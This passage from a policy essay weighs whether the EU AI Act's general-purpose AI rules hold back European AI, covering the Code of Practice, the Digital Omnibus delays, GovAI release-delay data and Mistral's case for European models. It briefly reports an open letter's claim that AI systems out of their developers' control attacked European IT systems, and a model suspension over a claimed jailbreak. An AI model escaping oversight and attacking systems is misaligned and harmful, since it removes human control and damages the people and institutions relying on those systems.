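Aleph Alpha told the AI Office that it would endorse two of the three chapters and leave out the one on systemic risk, which it did not need because it had given up on frontier models. xAI, by contrast, left out chapters on duties it does have, so it must show the Commission in some other way that it meets them. Meta must do the same for everything it declined to sign.

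Signing the Code is weak evidence that a company finds the rules easy to comply with. Iwry (2026), of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, calls the Code "quasi-mandatory" in practice because companies that stay out may face more scrutiny and legal uncertainty. But Mistral, the most prominent European model maker, signed all three chapters, which weakens the 2023 prediction that such rules would in effect prohibit European language models.

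### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration opposed EU regulation more broadly than most of the labs did. Vice President J.D. Vance attacked "excessive" regulation in Paris in February 2025, according to SpaceDaily. Trade talks then gave Washington leverage. Draghi said in his speech that Europe had accepted a trade deal "largely on American terms", partly because it relies on the United States for defence. In November 2025, days after the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's digital rules.

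It is hard to know how much American pressure influenced the amendments to the AI Act. American complaints about EU digital rules mostly concerned online platforms, digital taxes and competition law. The amendments kept the GPAI duties, which weigh most on American companies, and instead eased the rules for industrial firms, as Germany in particular had asked. Pressure from inside the EU therefore seems enough to explain most of the changes, though American pressure may have made the Commission readier to act.

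The Trump administration still opposed international AI regulation in the autumn of 2026, arguing that it would hold back innovation, and the president had dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, replied that good regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, and that the EU would keep enforcing its rules. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. Uuk reported that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss global rules with the new Congress but expected it to take time.

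### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Commission held to its July 2025 refusal on the GPAI duties but gave way on the high-risk rules within four months. By then it was already loosening other laws. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that von der Leyen promised business lighter rules in late 2024, and that from February 2025 the Commission proposed around a dozen "omnibus" bills, each amending several laws at once. Draghi's speech added weight to talks about the AI Act that were already under way.

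The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. The GPAI duties already applied, according to a Council of the EU document on the proposal, but most of the high-risk rules did not. Those rules were much easier to postpone because no company had yet had to comply with them. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May 2026. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, and said the law's main provisions would stay in place. The Council gave final approval on 29 June.

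| Rule | Original date | After the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems used in areas such as hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test environments ("regulatory sandboxes") | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| End of the grace period for marking AI-generated content | No grace period | 2 December 2026 |
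| GPAI duties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the GPAI duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The companies behind the July 2025 letter had asked for a two-year delay to both the high-risk rules and the general-purpose rules. They got 16 months for the main high-risk systems, 12 months for high-risk products, and no delay for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also changed some of the Act's requirements. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an exemption for machinery, whose AI safety requirements now come from the EU's machinery law. Germany had lobbied for such relief on behalf of manufacturers such as Siemens. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can limit how the AI Act applies where the law for that sector has similar requirements. The Omnibus tightened the Act in one respect, by banning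 AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

The main change for GPAI providers is that when one company makes both a model and the system that runs on it, the AI Office supervises the system as well as the model. National authorities still supervise systems in some areas, including law enforcement, border management, courts and financial institutions. OpenAI, which makes both ChatGPT and the models behind it, can thus deal mainly with one regulator instead of authorities in 27 countries. Mistral benefits in the same way because it sells a chatbot built on its own models, but a European start-up that builds on someone else's model does not benefit.

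The grace period for marking AI-generated content also helps some model makers, but only as providers of finished products such as chatbots and image generators. The core GPAI duties, the systemic-risk tier, the compute threshold and the maximum fines did not change.

### Too little or too much?

Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. She argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that a later deadline doesn't fix this. Most of those demands do remain, but the extra time has some value because companies can wait for the technical standards before they redesign their products.

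Businesses were also dissatisfied with the EU's simplification drive. Stan reports that the 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies Politico spoke to found it too slow, too costly and too complicated. Martynas Barysas of the employers' federation BusinessEurope said the effort was "drowning in the inertia" of technical talks. These complaints covered chemicals, energy and other sectors as well as AI, so they are weak evidence about the GPAI rules.

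In October 2026, 59 European founders, scientists and executives called the first Digital Omnibus "a welcome start" in The54's open letter *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). They asked the EU to turn its review of all its digital laws into "binding simplification". They specifically asked for a single legal regime for companies across the EU, common treatment of employee stock options, and legal certainty about reusing public data. In the chapter on simplification, they do not ask for lighter duties on model makers, and most of the letter is about money, computing power and talent.

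Digital-rights groups objected that the simplification drive went too far, both in delaying the AI Act and in weakening the GDPR. The GDPR changes are in a separate bill. According to Iwry, critics of the Omnibus itself saw the EU giving in to Big Tech lobbying. That description fits the delay to the high-risk rules better than it fits the GPAI rules, which are the part of the Act aimed most directly at the big American labs. People affected by automated hiring or credit decisions must now wait until December 2027 for protections the Act had promised for August 2026.

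By autumn 2026, the argument over the GPAI rules had moved to whether the Commission was enforcing them hard enough. According to AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU insisted that the law was powerful because it forces companies to reduce risks or face large fines or even bans. Critics in Europe complained about the slow pace of enforcement and the resources behind it.

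In November three organisations, The Future Society, the French AI safety centre CeSIA and the think tank Pour Demain, published an open letter to EU leaders. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. As Uuk summarises it, they argued that the latest models had acquired dangerous cyberattack abilities, and that AI systems out of their developers' control had attacked European IT systems. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with every further step the law allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to check providers' declared computing power and test results for itself, and to support Canada's proposed international body for AI stability.

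The signatories claim that these measures would benefit European companies. This is plausible for two groups. Firms that build on American models would get verified safety information, and European model makers, few of which have systemic-risk duties, would compete with rivals that could no longer save money by ignoring such duties. The claim is weakest for the most drastic measure, the Commission taking a leading model off the market, because every European company that had built a product on that model would have to find a replacement, perhaps a worse one.

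## Does the evidence show that the rules hold Europe back?

### Delayed and withheld models

European firms that build on foreign models lose out when those models arrive late or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), measures how often models are late or unavailable. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It compares availability in the EU and the UK with that in the US, and uses public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

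| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days (web app only) | None |

The researchers found 68 cases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The 68 cases seem to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to about 67. It would therefore be wrong to say that regulation kept 56 models from the EU.

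Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier to releasing models in Europe, especially where companies train models on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video faced more problems than text models. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release. However, Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, lists the Act among the three laws companies most commonly cite when a product reaches Europe late.

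GovAI's finding on the AI Act covers only a short period, because the GPAI duties applied only during the last ten months of the data and the Commission could not enforce them until two months after the data end. The causes of the delays are also partly guesswork. A company that dislikes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay with other causes, and a company in talks with a regulator may prefer to say nothing. The percentages also give minor and leading models equal weight.

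The 71-day wait was for consumer access to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus through its web app, at a time when the model ranked highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of model ability. Developers in the EU could use the model through Anthropic's programming interface as soon as Americans could, so a European start-up building a product on Claude did not have to wait.

Delays in releasing models in the EU have become rarer. Among public releases from the first five months of 2026, when the GPAI duties already applied, GovAI found none that reached the EU late. This is fairly good evidence that the duties alone don't keep models out, although companies may become more cautious now that a breach can cost them 3% of turnover.

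### Which laws do companies blame?

In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. A month earlier it had paused plans to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts after the Irish data protection authority objected, so the GDPR was probably its main concern.

In 2024 Apple held back its AI features, Apple Intelligence, from European iPhones. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that makes the largest platforms give rivals access on equal terms. Apple still offered the features on European Macs, which the DMA doesn't cover. The AI Act doesn't distinguish between phones and laptops, so it is very unlikely to have been the reason.

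*For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Apple again delayed an EU launch, this time of its new assistant, Siri AI, without giving a date. According to the Associated Press report *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (Chan, 2026), Apple said the Commission's reading of the DMA would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access to user data without essential protections. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products and that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption.

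These accounts are compatible. Apple could have launched Siri AI if it had opened the iPhone to rival assistants, but it chose not to. European iPhone owners lose a product, but European companies that make assistants, such as Mistral, could gain if Apple eventually has to give them equal access.

*Google adds three features to its AI plans* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google extended Gemini Spark, an agent that can use a customer's logged-in accounts to begin booking a flight, to more than 160 countries, but left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. Spark was still unavailable in Europe in September, and Google has given no reason. The AI Act does not apply in three of the four excluded markets, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Other plausible reasons are data protection, because Spark uses saved passwords, and competition law, because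 Google would soon be required to give rival assistants on Android the same abilities.

Companies also stagger launches for ordinary commercial reasons. Meta's Muse agent reached the EU in December 2026, after the US and Canada (Vegvari, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI Agent Expands to the European Union*). A later EU launch is not by itself evidence of a regulatory barrier.

### Are companies leaving?

In December 2022, the German initiative appliedAI and several national AI associations published a survey of 113 European start-ups and 15 venture capital firms about the AI Act. Half of the start-ups expected the Act to slow AI innovation in Europe, and 16% were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU. Of the 15 venture capital firms, 11 expected European start-ups to become less competitive.

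The survey is weak evidence about the GPAI rules. Its sponsors represent the AI industry, and start-ups that worried about the Act had the most reason to answer. It also covered a draft from before the GPAI rules took shape. Much of the worry was about the high-risk rules, since about a third of the start-ups expected their own systems to count as high-risk. The 16% figure combines two different decisions, and founders can consider a move without committing to it.

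Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness found that close to 30% of the European "unicorns" (start-ups worth more than $1 billion) founded between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, most of them to the US. The AI Act was still a proposal at the end of that period, so most of these companies must have had other reasons. The figure doesn't rule out that the Act is now adding to the problem. To test that, researchers would need to compare AI companies' moves before and after August 2025 with those of other technology companies.

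### Capital, computing power and a fragmented market

A shortage of capital is the most obvious alternative explanation. Draghi's report put the EU's share of global venture capital funds at 5%, against 52% for the US and 40% for China, and daily.dev's *European AI*, a summary of policy proposals by Mistral, gives the same 5% for Europe. CFG, a Brussels think tank, says Europe is at a structural disadvantage in access to "frontier-scale funding". Public money doesn't close the gap. In June 2026 the French government announced €655 million for AI, which Atlantico's *Mistral peut-il sauver l’Europe de son retard sur l’IA ?* (2026) called derisory next to the hundreds of billions the US is spending.

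A generation of frontier models now costs hundreds of millions of euros, and the next will cost billions, according to *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese commentary published by 虎嗅网. Compliance at about €1 million per model would be less than 1% of the current cost. Regulation could cost far more if it drives investors away from Europe, but the American lead in capital long predates the GPAI duties.

The EU is trying to catch up on computing power. In late July 2026 the Commission launched a €30 billion plan for seven large AI computing centres, according to 观察者网's *冯德莱恩想放弃追赶中美，欧盟企业不干了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Politico. A group of European companies led by Italy's Domyn is also training a frontier model that will support all the EU's official languages. Electricity prices are another handicap, since Draghi found that European companies pay two to three times as much as American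 ones. But chips and staff cost far more than electricity in a training run, so energy prices probably affect where companies build data centres more than whether Europe can train a leading model.

Even the money Europe has is spread thinly. It has 35 national language models and none is competitive, according to an interview with Piotr Sankowski (Kostanic, 2026). Sankowski, who signed The54's open letter in October, blames national silos. Paperjam, a Luxembourg business publication, reported a similar complaint from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who said he had signed hundreds of documents to set up companies in about ten European countries and had opened dozens of bank accounts.

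Like Draghi, Mensch argued that "regulation favours the big players". His examples make it hard to treat regulation and fragmentation as rival explanations, because fragmentation consists largely of 27 different sets of tax, company and employment law. Someone who says regulation holds Europe back may mean these laws rather than the AI Act.

In its policy proposals, Mistral AI describes Europe as home to "a vibrant pool of untapped talent" and proposes a fast-track visa, the "AI Blue Card", to bring in more. The54 thinks Europe is falling further behind every quarter in talent, companies and technological sovereignty. Both views could be right if Europe trains good researchers and then loses them to better-funded laboratories, which would again be mainly a problem of money.

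### How much weight does regulation deserve?

*The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), by Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, makes the best-known academic case that regulation is not the main cause of Europe's lag in technology. Bradford blames a fragmented single market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws that discourage risk, and Europe's failure to attract enough of the world's talent. The timing supports her, since Google, Amazon and Facebook already dominated their markets when the GDPR took effect in 2018, and OpenAI led in language models years before the EU had any rules for them.

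Timing is a weaker argument about the present, however, because a law can make it harder to close a gap it did not create. Economists have found large effects of this kind from the GDPR. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022), a study of 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store, concludes that the law led about a third of available apps to leave the store and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

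The study's result is a good reason to doubt any claim that digital regulation does no harm to innovation, but it doesn't transfer easily to the GPAI rules. The GDPR applied to every app developer who handled personal data, including hobbyists with no lawyer, while the GPAI duties apply to the far smaller number of companies that make models. The study does fit GovAI's results, since in both the law with a measurable effect was the GDPR.

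Bradford's explanation and the economists' findings can both be true. Capital and market size probably account for most of the gap with the US, while data protection law has delayed some products or made them scarcer. The effect of the GPAI duties is harder to find, partly because they cost most firms less than data protection law does and partly because they are so new.

### The UK comparison and legal certainty

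The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act but has kept data protection law similar to the EU's. In GovAI's data, the EU and UK differ by four percentage points, or about 15 of the 375 releases. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are the EU's more aggressive enforcement and its slower clarification of how data protection law applies to language models. The GPAI duties can explain little of the difference, since they did not exist for most of the period.

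The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it has not obviously become a leader in AI models. According to *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026), the release of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 made France third in the world for the capability of its AI models, behind the US and China. That puts France ahead of the UK, though the ranking presumably counts Google DeepMind, which is based in London, as American because of its owner. Comparing two countries can't isolate the effect of one law, but the result is evidence against the idea that the Act alone determines who can build good models.

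The UK comparison gives some support to the Commission's claim that legal certainty helps business. GovAI suggests that delays may have fallen because regulators clarified how data protection law applies to language models. It also suggests another explanation, that the AI companies matured, with experienced compliance teams and more to gain from selling everywhere. Both changes happened over the same years, so the data can't separate their effects. The UK's lower rate of delay could reflect clearer rules, milder enforcement, or both.

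Clearer rules also help a company only if uncertainty was holding it back. A company that doesn't know whether it may train on public posts can go ahead once a regulator says yes. Apple had a different problem in 2026, because the Commission had told it fairly clearly what the DMA required and Apple did not want to do it. For the GPAI duties, the Code of Practice probably removed some uncertainty, but it is still unclear whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Markeviciute warns that the EU's review of the Act's copyright provisions is another source of uncertainty, and that the most advanced models could become harder to get in Europe if the EU applies the results too rigidly.

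### Access and dependence in 2026

The US government caused the biggest interruption of access in 2026. It ordered Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and the more tightly restricted Mythos, offline worldwide three days after Fable's public release. It cited a claimed jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). The suspension began on 12 June and lasted 18 days, and European banks, hospitals and government departments lost some of their best tools, 虎嗅网 reported. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

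The suspension applied everywhere, so it did not put European companies behind American ones. But it showed them that a foreign government can switch off a product they rely on. If the Commission took a model off the EU market, only European users would lose it, so the competitive damage could be greater, even though the decision would be Europe's own.

Limited releases are a separate barrier to access. Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected organisations such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and the EU's cybersecurity agency got access only later. OpenAI has also restricted some specialised models to chosen partners. European firms outside these groups have to wait regardless of EU law.

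Mistral has cited such dependence as a reason to build European models. Investors valued the company at €21 billion in September 2026, and it plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). It reached that valuation while the GPAI duties applied and after signing the whole Code of Practice. Nobody can say what it would be worth without the rules, but the rules have not made it impossible to finance a European model maker.

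On 15 October Mensch published an essay, *Build or surrender*, arguing that Europe should not leave frontier models to the US and China. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarises his main arguments. European companies already pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year, and Mensch expects the same to happen with AI. A model's owner can raise prices, restrict uses or withdraw versions. Open models from abroad solve only part of this, because their makers decide what to release next and under which licence. He also argues that a state must be able to inspect and adapt the systems it relies on.

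None of these arguments is about the AI Act. 观察者网's *中美搁那争呢，咱欧洲也得入局* (2026) reports that a month later, Mensch told EU leaders that Europe had the necessary technology and talent and now needed speed, capital and close coordination between member states. He is not neutral, since Mistral is raising money and would benefit from a European preference for European models. But if he thought the GPAI duties were his company's main obstacle, he would have had good reason to tell that audience.

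Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued in September that Europeans can gain the most from AI without developing the frontier technology themselves. Max Junestrand, who runs the Swedish legal AI company Legora, agrees and considers a competitive European frontier laboratory unrealistic. His company builds on models it buys, so he has an interest too. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, gives another reason to concentrate on applications. It expects frontier models to converge quickly, because computing becomes more efficient and model makers cannot stop rivals from copying their work.

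One Mistral customer replaced the company's models with Chinese open models running on European servers and halved its costs, according to 虎嗅网. Mistral lost that business because its competitors were cheaper rather than because of the AI Act, whose duties also apply to Chinese companies that place models on the EU market.

If Europe concentrates on applications, the main danger is that the GPAI rules will delay foreign models or remove them from the European market, though GovAI has so far found no strong evidence of this. If Europe follows Mensch instead, the burden on its few model makers matters more, and that burden will grow as they train models large enough to count as a systemic risk.
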